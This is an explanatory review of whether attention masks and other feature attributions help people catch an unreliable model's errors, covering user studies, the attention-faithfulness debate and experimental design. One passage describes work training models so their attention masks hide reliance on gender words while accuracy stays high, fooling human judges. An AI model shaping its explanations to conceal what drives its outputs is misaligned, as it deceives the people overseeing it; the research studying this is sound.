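# Whether attention-based explanations help people use advice from an unreliable predictive model

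## The question and why it is asked

An attention-based explanation highlights the words of a text, or the regions of an image, that a machine-learning model weighted heavily to reach its answer. Designers show these highlights to people who have to decide whether to take the model's advice. They hope that seeing what the model relied on will help people recognize when to ignore its advice. Researchers have tested whether it does in experiments with human participants since the late 2010s, and their results conflict.

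In *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) tested whether highlighting the words an algorithm picked out as toxic helps people judge online comments. Participants read a comment from a Wikipedia discussion page and guessed what share of other readers would find it toxic: under a quarter, a quarter to a half, a half to three quarters, or more. The model's answer to the same question appeared to the right of the comment, and the words it had picked out as toxic had a red background. The instructions warned that the model was "not entirely reliable".

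Automatic toxicity detectors are fast and consistent, but they make mistakes when words are spelled oddly or when meaning depends on context. People are slow but good at judging context and edge cases. Using both could in principle combine these strengths, provided the person knows which of the detector's answers to keep.

### The terms

The computer's answer comes from a classifier, a program that assigns inputs to categories. Engineers train it on examples that people have labelled. Its output for a comment is a prediction of the label that people would give it.

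*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) uses "explanation" to mean any text or picture that helps a person understand how the parts of an input relate to the model's prediction. The red words are one kind of explanation, an attention mask, which marks the words or image regions that the model's attention component passed on or weighted heavily. A heat map similarly marks parts of an image with a coloured overlay, but it need not come from an attention component. Both are types of feature attribution, which scores each part of an input by its importance to one prediction.

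An unreliable model is one whose predictions carry some information but are wrong often enough that following all of them is a poor policy. A person using such a model has to decide which predictions to follow, whereas they could ignore every prediction from a model that carried no information.

### What better use of advice means

To use advice from an unreliable model well, a person must follow the prediction when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Accepting a wrong prediction is called overreliance, and rejecting a correct one is called underreliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies on the subject and adopts a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference.

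Accuracy alone does not reveal whether they can. Suppose the task has only two possible answers. The model is right in a share *a* of the cases, and the person follows right predictions at a rate *f* and overrules wrong ones at a rate *o*. The share of correct final answers is then

*a · f* + (1 − *a*) *· o*.

Now suppose an explanation does nothing except make its readers more compliant, so that *f* rises by some amount *d* and *o* falls by the same amount. Accuracy changes by (2*a* − 1) *· d*. With a model that is right 75% of the time, ten points of extra compliance yield five points of extra accuracy. With a model that is right half the time they yield nothing, and at 40% they cost two points. In none of these cases has anyone become better at telling good advice from bad. (With four possible answers, as in the toxicity task, the formula gives only a ceiling, because a person who rightly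 overrules the model can still pick another wrong answer.)

Something close to this happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. The advice came from GPT-5.1, a language model made by OpenAI, and the researchers chose the cars so that it was right on exactly 75% of them. Half the participants also read a written explanation of the advice; nobody saw a mask. Explanations raised the rate at which people followed right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. The rate at which they overruled wrong advice went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Final decisions became about three percentage points more accurate, but that gain depended on the advice usually being right. Some participants saw separate verdicts on the photographs and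 the specifications as well as explanations. Compared with people who saw only the advice, they followed right advice more (77.4% against 67.8%) and overruled wrong advice less (35.4% against 43.8%). The two differences are nearly equal in size, as they would be if people had simply become more compliant.

A more demanding standard is complementary performance, where person and model together are more accurate than either alone. Carton and colleagues argue that explanations must meet this standard to be worth having for the quality of decisions, since otherwise one could leave the task to whichever does better. This seems right as a test of person and model together, but a little too strict as a test of the explanation, which may improve a person's use of advice without making the pair more accurate than either alone.

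*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) objects to grading reliance by results at all. It describes two loan applications with identical details and the same prediction, where one borrower later repays and the other defaults. On the usual definition, following the model was appropriate in one case and a mistake in the other, although no one could have told them apart. Fok would instead ask whether the person deferred to whichever party was more likely to be right. This is a good reason not to blame a person for a single decision. Over many cases, the two rates still measure something useful, as long as the cases contain some clue that a careful person could use.

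Trusting the model more is different from using its advice well. Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is what people do, and Raees and Papangelis point out that either can occur without the other. A person may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, or distrust it and have to rely on it anyway. Measuring agreement, the share of decisions in which the final answer matches the prediction, is also not enough because it doesn't distinguish good advice from bad.

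Whether people like an explanation is also a poor guide to whether it helps them. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020), Buçinca, Lin and colleagues had people judge the fat content of meals from photographs, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. One kind of explanation showed four similar meals, and the other listed the ingredients the system had supposedly recognised. Participants caught the system's errors better with the similar meals but preferred and trusted the ingredient lists more, so choosing a design by questionnaire would have led to the less helpful one.

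Speed is useful in itself, and a platform with a long queue of comments may well pay for a mask that lets moderators read faster. But moderators can read faster and still make exactly the same mistakes.

### The argument for showing a mask

Ribeiro and colleagues gave the classic statement of the hope when they introduced LIME, a feature-attribution method that works on any classifier. In their illustration a model predicts that a patient has the flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The doctor knows things about flu that the model may not have picked up, and can use that knowledge to accept or reject the prediction once its reasons are in view. Applied to masks, the argument runs:

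1. The mask shows what the model relied on for this prediction.
2. A wrong prediction often rests on visibly bad grounds.
3. The person notices the bad grounds.
4. The person overrules the prediction.

Models can base their predictions on irrelevant features. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christian and atheist with 94% accuracy on the standard test. The explanations showed that its predictions depended on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheist class.

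They also deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in front of snow and no husky did. The classifier in effect learned to detect snow. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, first without explanations and then with the influential image regions marked. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or background as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

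This is good evidence that marked regions can expose a flaw, but weaker evidence for the argument above. The students had all taken a graduate course in machine learning, and no comparison group took a second look at the photographs without the markings. More importantly, the students were judging the model as a whole and didn't have to decide whether to keep its answer for each photograph.

The set of ten photographs was balanced, so the classifier's "wolf" answers presumably covered four real wolves on snow and one husky on snow. A person who relied only on the markings and overruled every "wolf" answer based on snow would have corrected one wrong answer but changed four right ones to wrong.

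### Where the argument can break

Each of the four steps can fail. First, the mask may not show what the model relied on. Faithfulness, the degree to which it does, depends on how the mask is computed. Fok argues that for a single decision faithfulness is largely irrelevant, and that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. If the question is where Einstein was born and the system highlights a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that names Ulm, the reader can check the answer regardless of how the system reached it. The four-step argument does depend on faithfulness, because the person has to infer that an answer is wrong from the model's grounds for it, and a mask that misrepresents those grounds would undermine the inference.

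A model may also make a wrong prediction for reasons that look sensible. Fok gives the example of a film review that opens with delight at the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. A model labels the review positive, and the highlighted words seem to support that label. The highlighting doesn't reveal the error, which a reader can find only by reading to the end. The problem may be worse in the toxicity task. Carton and colleagues suggest that finding the offensive words may be easy and that the hard part may be judging how the public will take them. An insult highlighted in red looks the same whether the model has put the comment in the right band or the wrong one.

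The person using the advice may also not check the mask, because checking takes effort, and Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that people economise on mental effort even in medical diagnosis. Someone who does check may explain away an odd highlight.

Even a person who notices that a model's answer rests on bad grounds can go wrong by rejecting the answer. Suppose a model diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights a blemish outside the lung. Fok agrees that this should raise concern, but the patient may still have cancer, and overruling the model would then replace a correct answer with an incorrect one. If the doctor doesn't reject the diagnosis because of the highlight, they still have to make their own from scratch, so the explanation has saved no time.

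Experiments on people's decisions test this whole chain at once. When a mask makes no difference, the result alone does not show which link failed. A benefit is also ambiguous, because red highlighting might draw readers' attention to an insult they would have missed in a long comment, improving their own judgment without giving them any insight into the model.

### The problem in 2026

Models have improved greatly since the first of these experiments, but a recent study suggests that the difficulty remains, at least in the cases where a human check would be most useful. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,886 questions that ranged from reading comprehension to spotting deceptive behaviour by an AI assistant. On the main test set, GPT-5-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, got 68.9% right, compared with 49.9% for the majority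 vote of lay participants.

The researchers then selected questions on which the model was least confident. For these, 46 participants saw the model's two likeliest answers, each with a short written explanation but no mask, before answering themselves. The analysis covers 122 questions. The model had answered 46 correctly and 76 incorrectly, so it was unreliable on this selection.

Participants adopted the model's suggestion 77.0% of the time when the model was right and 61.0% of the time when it was wrong. They could tell the difference to some extent, but they still adopted most of the wrong suggestions. Those who adopted a wrong suggestion gave a correct answer in 22.0% of cases, presumably because the second of the two suggestions was sometimes right. Those who rejected a wrong suggestion answered correctly in 28.9% of cases.

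Assisted participants were 17.4 percentage points more accurate than unassisted ones when the model was right. When it was wrong, they were 5.3 points more accurate, but this difference was not statistically significant. They reached 38.3% accuracy overall, slightly above the model's 37.7%, mostly by accepting correct suggestions.

Deference only partly explains the results, because these questions were hard. Unaided participants had correctly answered only 19.3% of the questions the model got wrong, so many of those who overruled it had no better answer. No group saw the two answers without the explanations, so it is unclear whether the explanations made people more or less deferential.

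When Xu and colleagues read through individual questions, they found that suggestions helped most where they made checking easier, such as by narrowing a long text down to one hypothesis. On tedious questions, people tended to use a wrong suggestion as a shortcut instead of doing the careful reading the question needed. An attention mask also points to a few words in a long text, so it could help readers in the same way or lead them to take the same shortcut.

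## Making the mask and checking what it can reveal

The argument for showing a mask is based on the claim that it shows what the model relied on. Whether it does depends on how the attention component works and how a designer turns its output into highlighting.

### Soft and hard attention

A neural network converts each word of a text into a vector, which is a list of numbers. An encoder then adjusts each vector to reflect the surrounding words, so that "sick" has different numbers in "sick child" and "sick guitar solo". To classify the whole text, the network combines these vectors into one, and the attention component controls how much each word contributes.

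Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, describe the recipe behind the many variants of soft attention. Every word gets a weight, no weight is negative, and the weights add up to 1. The network multiplies each vector by its weight and adds up the results:

*summary* = *α*₁*h*₁ + *α*₂*h*₂ + … + *α*ₙ*h*ₙ,

where *h*₁ is the vector of the first word and *α*₁ its weight. A designer can shade each word according to its weight, or highlight only the words above some cutoff. With a cutoff, the words left unmarked still contributed a little to the prediction.

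In hard attention each weight is either 0 or 1, so the network either keeps a word or hides it, and the mask is the list of kept words. The part of the network that makes the prediction receives only those words. For this reason, even Jain and Wallace (2019), whose *Attention is not Explanation* is a well-known critique of soft attention, accept that the kept words are responsible for the output "by construction".

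This guarantee has a gap, because a separate part of the network chooses which words to keep, and that part processes the whole text. If it kept a comma from every hostile comment and a full stop from every friendly one, the predicting part could learn this code and classify every comment correctly, but the user would see only highlighted punctuation.

### A model that highlights personal attacks

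Two years before their toxicity experiment, Carton, Mei and Resnick built a hard-attention model that finds and highlights personal attacks in Wikipedia comments (*Extractive Adversarial Networks*, 2018). They started from a 2016 method by Tao Lei, Regina Barzilay and Tommi Jaakkola, which looks for the smallest set of words that supports an accurate prediction. A minimal set can mislead in moderation, because if a comment contains three insults and the mask highlights only one, the comment's writer may conclude that the other two were acceptable.

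The model consists of three recurrent neural networks, which process a text word by word and carry information forward as they go:

1. The **generator** goes through the comment and marks each word 1 (keep) or 0 (hide).
2. The **predictor** receives the kept words and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Its target is the label, the share of crowdworkers who judged the comment to be an attack.
3. The **adversarial predictor** tries to predict the same label from the hidden words.

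Carton and colleagues trained the three together on a collection of roughly 100,000 labelled comments. Training adjusts each predictor to reduce its own squared error. It adjusts the generator to reduce a cost with four terms:

*cost* = (predictor's score − label)²
+ *λ*₁ × (number of words kept)
+ *λ*₁*λ*₂ × (number of switches between kept and hidden words)
+ *λ*₃ × (adversary's score on the hidden words − adversary's score on an empty text)²

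The first term rewards keeping the words the predictor needs. The second penalises each kept word, and the third penalises each switch between kept and hidden words, which favours whole phrases over scattered words. These three terms come from the 2016 method.

The fourth term is new. Suppose a comment opens with "you are an idiot" and closes with "get a life". Either phrase might be enough for an accurate prediction, so the first three terms favour a mask that covers only one. But the other phrase then remains among the hidden words, where it raises the adversary's score above the score for an empty text and so increases the loss. Covering both phrases therefore gives a lower loss.

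But the blanks gave the adversary an unfair clue, because they showed that a comment had contained attacks. To remove the clue, Carton and colleagues sorted each training batch by label and gave a random half of the comments the mask of the comment at the opposite end of the ranking. A friendly comment might then have large parts blanked out and a hostile one none, so counting blanks no longer helped. They did this only for the adversary, so the main predictor could still learn something from how many words the generator kept, which is a mild form of the punctuation code above.

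### Why mild comments come with an empty mask

When the generator hides every word, the predictor's score depends only on its bias, a constant *b* in the last layer:

*score of an empty mask* = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᵇ).

Engineers usually start *b* near zero, which gives an empty mask a score of about 0.5. This is a poor default when most comments contain no attack, because the generator has to highlight harmless words to lower the score. Carton and colleagues set *b* to −2.94, so that an empty mask gets a score of 0.05.

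Their settings, *λ*₁ = 0.0015 and *λ*₂ = 2, strongly favour empty masks. If the second term is a plain count of words, highlighting a single word in the middle of a comment adds a penalty of 0.0015 for the word and 0.003 for each of the two switches, or 0.0075 in total. For a comment that no crowdworker considered an attack, the squared error of an empty mask is only 0.05², or 0.0025, so even a highlight that made the prediction perfect would reduce the error by less than the penalty. Under the old default of 0.5, the error would have been 0.25, about 33 times the penalty. If we also count the adversary's term and assume that both predictors are accurate, highlighting lowers the total loss only once about a tenth of the crowdworkers see an attack.

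Carton and colleagues suggest that explaining "why" really means explaining "why not", so the highlighted words show what sets a comment apart from an ordinary one. This works for toxicity because it has a natural default. They point out that it would not work for beer reviews, where there is no obvious rating to assume.

A person checking the model's advice sees little or no highlighting with a low prediction, whether it is right or wrong. In one published example, a commenter insists on the right to edit their own talk page. In another, a commenter writes sarcastically that an anarchist who supports "intellectual property" is amazing. The model gave both comments a score of 0.057, barely above the score for an empty mask, and almost nothing is highlighted in either. The first comment was labeled 0.1, so the prediction was close, but the second was labeled 0.3, so the model had missed the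 sarcasm. Masks of this kind can help expose false alarms, but they add almost nothing to the low score itself when the model misses an attack.

### How closely the masks match human highlighting

To judge the masks, Carton and colleagues asked 40 undergraduates to highlight the personal attacks in 1,089 comments, with about four students to a comment. A word counted as part of an attack if a majority had marked it. Precision is the share of the model's highlighted words that belong to this human version. Recall is the share of the human version that the model found. F1 combines the two into one score and is low if either is low. They obtained these results on individual words:

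| Source of the highlighting | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-counting classifier, strongest words | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| LIME applied to a recurrent network | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Original 2016 method | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| The same with the default set to 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| The same with the adversarial predictor added | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Individual students, on average | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

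The full model performs nearly as well as an average student. Changing one constant accounts for more than half of the improvement over the original method, and the adversary accounts for the rest, almost entirely by raising recall. The model classifies 95% of comments correctly, the same as a recurrent network without a mask.

But the near-tie with people makes the model look somewhat better than it is. The students agreed only moderately about individual words, partly because including an article or an adverb is a matter of taste, and this lowers their score. On a looser measure that counts an attack as found if the highlighting touches any part of it, the students scored 0.72 and the model 0.61.

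Carton and colleagues doubted that a mask resembling human highlighting was necessarily best for moderators. They warned that a mask gives the model "another way to be wrong" and may make people overconfident in its predictions. Their later experiment tested full, partial and keyword masks on readers.

### Two meanings of "attention-based"

So far "attention" has meant a component inside the model, but many writers also use the term for any picture of what mattered to a prediction. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, use it for five kinds of heat map. One is LIME, which hides parts of the image and fits a simple model to the changes in the output. Another is Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to measure how much the output would change if a value inside the network changed slightly. They found no benefit from any of the five in their experiment, which used an image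 classifier with no attention component.

Evidence about faithfulness does not carry over from one meaning of "attention" to the other. If soft attention weights misrepresent a text classifier, that is not evidence about Grad-CAM on photographs of birds, because the two methods use different inputs and calculations. Even methods meant for the same job can conflict, as the title of *Order in the Court: Explainable AI Methods Prone to Disagreement* (2021) indicates. *Order in the Court* also repeats other researchers' question about why anyone should worry whether attention is faithful when other methods are designed to measure importance.

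Evidence about how people respond to highlighting carries over better between methods, because users see red words or a coloured patch and usually don't know what computed them. If they skip the highlighting, or take its mere presence as a sign that the model is competent, they will probably do so whatever the method. An experiment with Grad-CAM can therefore provide a good deal of evidence about how people treat highlighting, but very little about whether attention weights would have marked more useful regions.

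Some methods belong to both families. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) describes Grad-SAM, which multiplies attention weights by their gradients. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that such combinations generally do better than attention alone. Comparing experiments on "attention-based explanations" therefore requires checking which formula each one used.

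### The dispute over faithfulness

Soft attention weights became popular as explanations partly because the network already computes them. Jain and Wallace tested whether the weights are suitable as explanations, using networks with recurrent encoders on film reviews, news articles, hospital discharge notes and several other kinds of text.

They first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, its gradient and the change in the output when they deleted the word. They measured agreement with a correlation that equals 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation between attention and gradients averaged 0.37 for film reviews and only about 0.1 for telling hockey messages from baseball messages. It rose to about 0.65 on both tasks when they replaced the recurrent encoder with a simple one that keeps each word's vector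 separate from its neighbours.

Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights and left everything else in the network alone. In one scathing film review, the original weights emphasised "waste". They found another set that emphasised "was", and the model's score stayed at 0.01, strongly negative. They argue that the two words can't both be responsible for the output, so highlighting "waste" is misleading. Randomly shuffling the weights for this review typically moved the score by just 0.006.

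The main exception was a task where the model predicted from a discharge note whether a patient had diabetes. When it predicted diabetes, altering the weights did change the prediction. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few telltale words are almost enough to identify such cases. Toxicity may be similar, since the word-counting classifier in the 2018 study highlighted very little text, yet its highlights at least partly covered 70% of the attacks that students had marked.

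Serrano and Smith held attention to a lower standard, asking only whether the weights correctly rank the importance of the vectors that enter the attention component, and ignoring what the encoder had done before that. In one test they removed the sentence with the highest weight, and separately a random one. In 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the classification. In another test they removed items in order of importance, as ranked by either attention or gradients, until the classification changed. For every network with an encoder, the texts on which the gradient ranking needed fewer removals outnumbered those on which the attention ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1. Without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

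Both papers thus trace much of the trouble to the encoder. In Wiegreffe and Pinter's example, from *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, the vector in the position of "movie" may be 80% "movie" and 20% "the" and "good" by the time attention is applied. If that vector gets a high weight, the screen highlights "movie", even if "good" was the word that mattered.

The same two researchers, Wiegreffe and Pinter, had written the best-known reply to the critics, *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They found the weak correlations convincing but objected to the swapped weights, because no trained network had produced them. Jain and Wallace had searched for them separately for each text. An average film review has 179 words, so it is unsurprising that some other combination of weights gives the same answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention offers *an* explanation,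 which need not be the only one.

In a stricter test, researchers trained a second network to match the first one's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible, and its predictions matched well. They then gave each network's attention weights to a much simpler classifier that processes every word in isolation. On film reviews, this classifier reached an F1 of 0.905 with the original weights and 0.863 with equal weights for all words, but only 0.700 with the second network's weights. The original weights had captured something about which words matter that the second network's weights lacked.

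Their easiest test to run may be the most useful for a designer. They gave every word equal weight, retrained the network, and measured how much worse it performed. When the task was sorting news articles into world and business, F1 fell from 0.964 to 0.960. As they put it, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it"; if a network performs equally well without learned attention weights, those weights are a weak basis for highlighting words.

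The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest, since Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that networks can make the same predictions with quite different attention. One explanation among several may be good enough for a developer studying a model, but it is less satisfactory for a person deciding whether to overrule a single prediction. If the model would have reached the same answer without the highlighted words, their apparent irrelevance is a poor reason to reject that answer.

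Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed how badly a mask can mislead when someone wants it to. They trained models to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, with data chosen so that gender was a strong clue. A recurrent model put about half of its attention on words such as "she" and "Mr". They then added a penalty for attention to those words:

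*penalty* = −*λ* log(1 − *attention on gender words*).

Attention on gender words fell below 0.01%, while accuracy remained above 96%. Models given text without the gender words reached only about 93%, so the altered model was evidently still using those words. A related test on a different task showed one way this can happen. The encoder had already copied the gender information into the vectors of neighbouring words, so the model needed no attention on the pronouns.

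Pruthi and colleagues showed 50 highlighted biographies from each version to three graduate students. The students said that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions with the original attention and 0% with the altered attention. They also rated how well the highlighting captured what drove the predictions, on a scale from 1 to 4, and gave the original masks 3.00 and the altered ones 2.67. Three judges are too few to estimate how often people in general would be fooled, but the experiment shows that a plausible mask can hide what the reader needs to know. It is weaker evidence about masks from ordinary training, which doesn't penalise the model for attention that reveals the basis for its predictions.

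### What newer models change

Most of this work used small recurrent networks with a single layer of attention. Current language models have many layers, each with many attention heads that compute separate weights, so a designer has to decide which of hundreds of masks to show. The simplest choice is to average them.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, found that averaging attention across heads was unreliable, so they learned how much weight to give each head. They deleted random parts of the input, recorded how much less likely the model's answer became, and fitted one coefficient per head to predict these changes. A passage's importance is the sum of each head's attention to it, weighted by these coefficients. In one example, a model had to name the shortest field goal in a football report. One head attended mainly to the three distances that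 the model mentioned in its answer, while two others attended to unrelated parts of the text. The learned combination predicted the effects of deletion about as well as methods that need many deletions for every new text.

*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) tested highlighting on cases where it was known what should be highlighted. Five language models were given passages that contradicted what they had memorised, for instance that the Welsh football club Newport County has its headquarters in Ankara. A model that answers "Ankara" must have used the passage, so good highlighting should point there. Plain attention did poorly in most settings. A method that relies on the attention heads most involved in using the passage did best, though every method got worse as passages grew longer. A popular gradient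 method also did poorly, which supports Jain and Wallace's own warning against treating gradients as the truth.

Another approach is to alter the attention and see whether the model's behaviour changes. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) increased the attention on articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16% to 24% in several language models. Two models behaved much as before, a third seemed to get slightly worse, and the effects on a fourth roughly cancelled out. They conclude that these words matter through what the model has stored in their vectors, not through the attention they receive. The evidence is only suggestive, because the models had at most 3.2 billion parameters and the shift in attention was confirmed only over short distances.

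Recent work supports the critics' doubts about raw attention weights, but it also supports their opponents' view that attention contains useful information. Some developers still display the raw weights. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) explains which laws apply to a legal case by pointing to the sentences with the most attention, and checks the result by deleting those sentences and seeing whether the prediction changes. Anyone planning an experiment can run this check, and it makes sense to run it separately on right and wrong predictions. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026), which learns from attention how much each region of an image matters, takes its training examples only from cases that the model answered correctly. Training on these cases doesn't establish how accurate such estimates are for wrong answers,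 where users need them most.

### Why a faithful mask may still reveal nothing

Even if a mask passes all of these tests, it may not help a person decide whether to keep the model's answer. Serrano and Smith would call a model interpretable if it gives a faithful account of a wrong answer. That is reasonable for someone studying the model, but a person deciding whether to keep the answer also needs the masks on wrong predictions to look different from the masks on right ones.

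Masks often won't reveal a model's errors, for instance when a toxicity model picks out the right words but wrongly predicts how people will take them. Making masks resemble human highlighting could make this worse, because a mask that always marked what a person would mark would look sensible on every comment, including those the model got wrong.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) provides a measured case from a language model. The model received an instruction not to use a certain word, and sometimes used it anyway. Where the pull towards the word was strong, the share of attention on the forbidden word in the instruction averaged 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded. The share on "Do not" was 0.006 both times. A user shown these weights as a mask could not have told a failure from a success. (The figures are averages over attention heads, and given the results of Cohen-Wang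 and colleagues, some individual head might have separated the two.)

The reader must also be able to recognise a bad mask. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) notes that attention can help diagnose a faulty model if it focuses on the wrong parts of the input, provided that someone knows which parts are wrong. Most people can tell that a model detecting insults should not focus on the word "the", but far fewer know which part of a chest scan should matter.

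In principle, a mask could be useful without being faithful. If the highlighting happened to scatter whenever the model was about to make a mistake, readers could treat scattered highlighting as a warning. But a single number for the model's confidence might give the same warning with less reading.

### How much an informative mask could help

Some invented numbers give a sense of scale. Suppose a model is right half the time. Its mask looks odd on 5% of its right predictions and on 30% of its wrong ones, so an odd mask is six times as common when the model is wrong. Out of 1,000 predictions:

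| | Odd mask | Ordinary mask | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction right | 25 | 475 | 500 |
| Prediction wrong | 150 | 350 | 500 |
| Share right | 14% | 58% | 50% |

The model is right 50% of the time overall, but only 14% of the time when the mask is odd. When the mask is ordinary, the model is still right only 58% of the time, because 350 of its 500 wrong predictions have ordinary masks.

Suppose a person who is right 55% of the time when working alone follows the model whenever the mask looks ordinary and ignores it whenever the mask looks odd. They get 475 cases right by following the model and 55% of the other 175, about 96, by their own judgment, for a total of 571 out of 1,000, or 57%. Using a fairly informative mask without error therefore improves their accuracy by two percentage points over working alone.

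The gain depends heavily on how accurate the person is alone. Someone who is right 50% of the time would reach 56%, but someone who is right 60% of the time would fall to 58%, because they would follow the model on ordinary masks when their own judgment was better. If the task had only two possible answers, the person who is right 55% of the time could reach 62.5% by choosing the opposite of the model's answer whenever the mask was odd. With four bands of toxicity, a person who knows that the model's band is probably wrong still doesn't know which of the other three is right.

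These figures also assume, optimistically, that people are equally accurate whether the mask is odd or ordinary. Sarcasm or strange spelling may confuse the person as well as the model. If the person's accuracy on the odd-mask cases were 45%, their overall accuracy would be 55.4%, and the mask would have barely improved it.

Odd masks are less useful when the model is more accurate. If the model is right 90% of the time and the mask behaves as before, 75 of 1,000 predictions have odd masks, and 45 of those are right. The model is right in 60% of the cases where its mask looks odd, so the person who is right 55% of the time should follow it even then.

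Before recruiting participants for the main study, an experimenter can estimate how often masks look odd on right predictions and on wrong ones. A few people who don't know the correct answers look at a sample of predictions with their masks and mark each mask as odd or ordinary. A second group should see the same predictions without masks and mark the ones they doubt, because the first group may call a mask odd just because they disagree with the prediction. If odd masks are equally common on right and wrong predictions, readers can't catch errors by inspecting the highlighting. Any benefit in the main study would then have to come from something else, such as readers noticing an insult they would have skipped.

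## Choosing the cases, the model's accuracy and the comparison groups

After finding a mask worth testing, an experimenter must choose the cases that participants will judge. This choice determines how often the model is right, which alone can make the same mask look like a success or a failure.

### The model's accuracy on the test cases

Let *a* again be the model's accuracy, and let *r* and *w* be the rates at which people agree with it when it is right and when it is wrong. For a choice between two answers, the earlier accuracy formula is then

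*final accuracy* = *a · r* + (1 − *a*) *·* (1 − *w*).

Suppose people agree with 70% of predictions, whether right or wrong, and a mask raises both rates to 90%:

| Model's accuracy | Final accuracy at 70% agreement | Final accuracy at 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 82% |
| 70% | 58% | 66% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 46% | 42% |

With the most accurate model, the mask adds 16 points without helping anyone spot an error. More generally, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) prove in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that if people can't tell right advice from wrong, and the model is right more than half the time, their expected accuracy rises linearly with how often they agree with the model and never exceeds the model's own.

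A well-known result from Lai and Tan (2018), *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, fits this pattern closely. Crowdworkers decided whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a simple classifier that was right 87% of the time. Workers who saw only the prediction got 61.9% right, while those who also saw the ten most heavily weighted words shaded in blue got 72.5% right. The classifier had no attention component, so the shading was a feature attribution, not an attention mask. Workers who saw the shading agreed with 78.7% of the predictions. If they had chosen at random which predictions to follow, the formula gives an expected accuracy of 71.2%, so telling good advice from bad added little more than one percentage point to their score.

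How often people agree with a model doesn't, on its own, show how well they use its advice. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a model that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow two-thirds of its advice. Their final accuracy could be 100% if they overrule only wrong predictions, or 33.3% if they overrule only right ones.

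Setting the model's accuracy to 50% is appealing because the formula then reduces to ½ + ½(*r* − *w*), so people's accuracy can rise only if they get better at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

Another option is to match the model's accuracy to people's. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, listed eight earlier experiments on explanations and found that in all of them the model alone did better than the people it assisted, so participants would have done best by always agreeing. For their own experiments, they first measured how well unaided people judged whether beer and book reviews were positive (87% and 85% correct), then picked 50 reviews of each kind on which the model was right 84% of the time. This removes most of the reward for blind agreement, but not the effect of compliance. At 84%, if people agree ten points more often with right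 and wrong predictions alike, their final accuracy rises by nearly seven points.

With more than two options, the second term of the formula becomes (1 − *a*) · (1 − *w*) · *c*, where *c* is the chance that someone who overrules a wrong prediction then picks the right answer. In a task with four bands of toxicity, a person who guesses among the other three has a *c* of one third. If the model is right half the time, raising agreement from 70% to 90% then lifts accuracy from 40% to about 47%. More agreement stops raising accuracy only when the model's accuracy falls to 25%, which is what guessing would achieve. A 50% accurate model is therefore a neutral test for two options but not for four. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) notes that a person and a model together may settle on an answer that neither had proposed, so the researchers also need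 to record which answer people gave.

### Room for improvement

Even a perfect mask can't help much if the person and the model fail on the same cases. The room for improvement is the share of cases in which at least one of them is right, minus the accuracy of the better one alone.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured how often people and a model made errors on the same questions. They used 3,957 questions, including factual questions and judgments about whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. The majority answer of three unaided people was right 62.5% of the time, and Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic, was right 65.3% of the time. At least one of the two was right on 78.0% of the questions, so always choosing the right answer when either gave it would improve on the model's accuracy by almost 13 points. Both were wrong on 22%, compared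 with about 13% if their errors had been independent. The overlap therefore lowered the highest accuracy possible from choosing between the two answers by about nine points.

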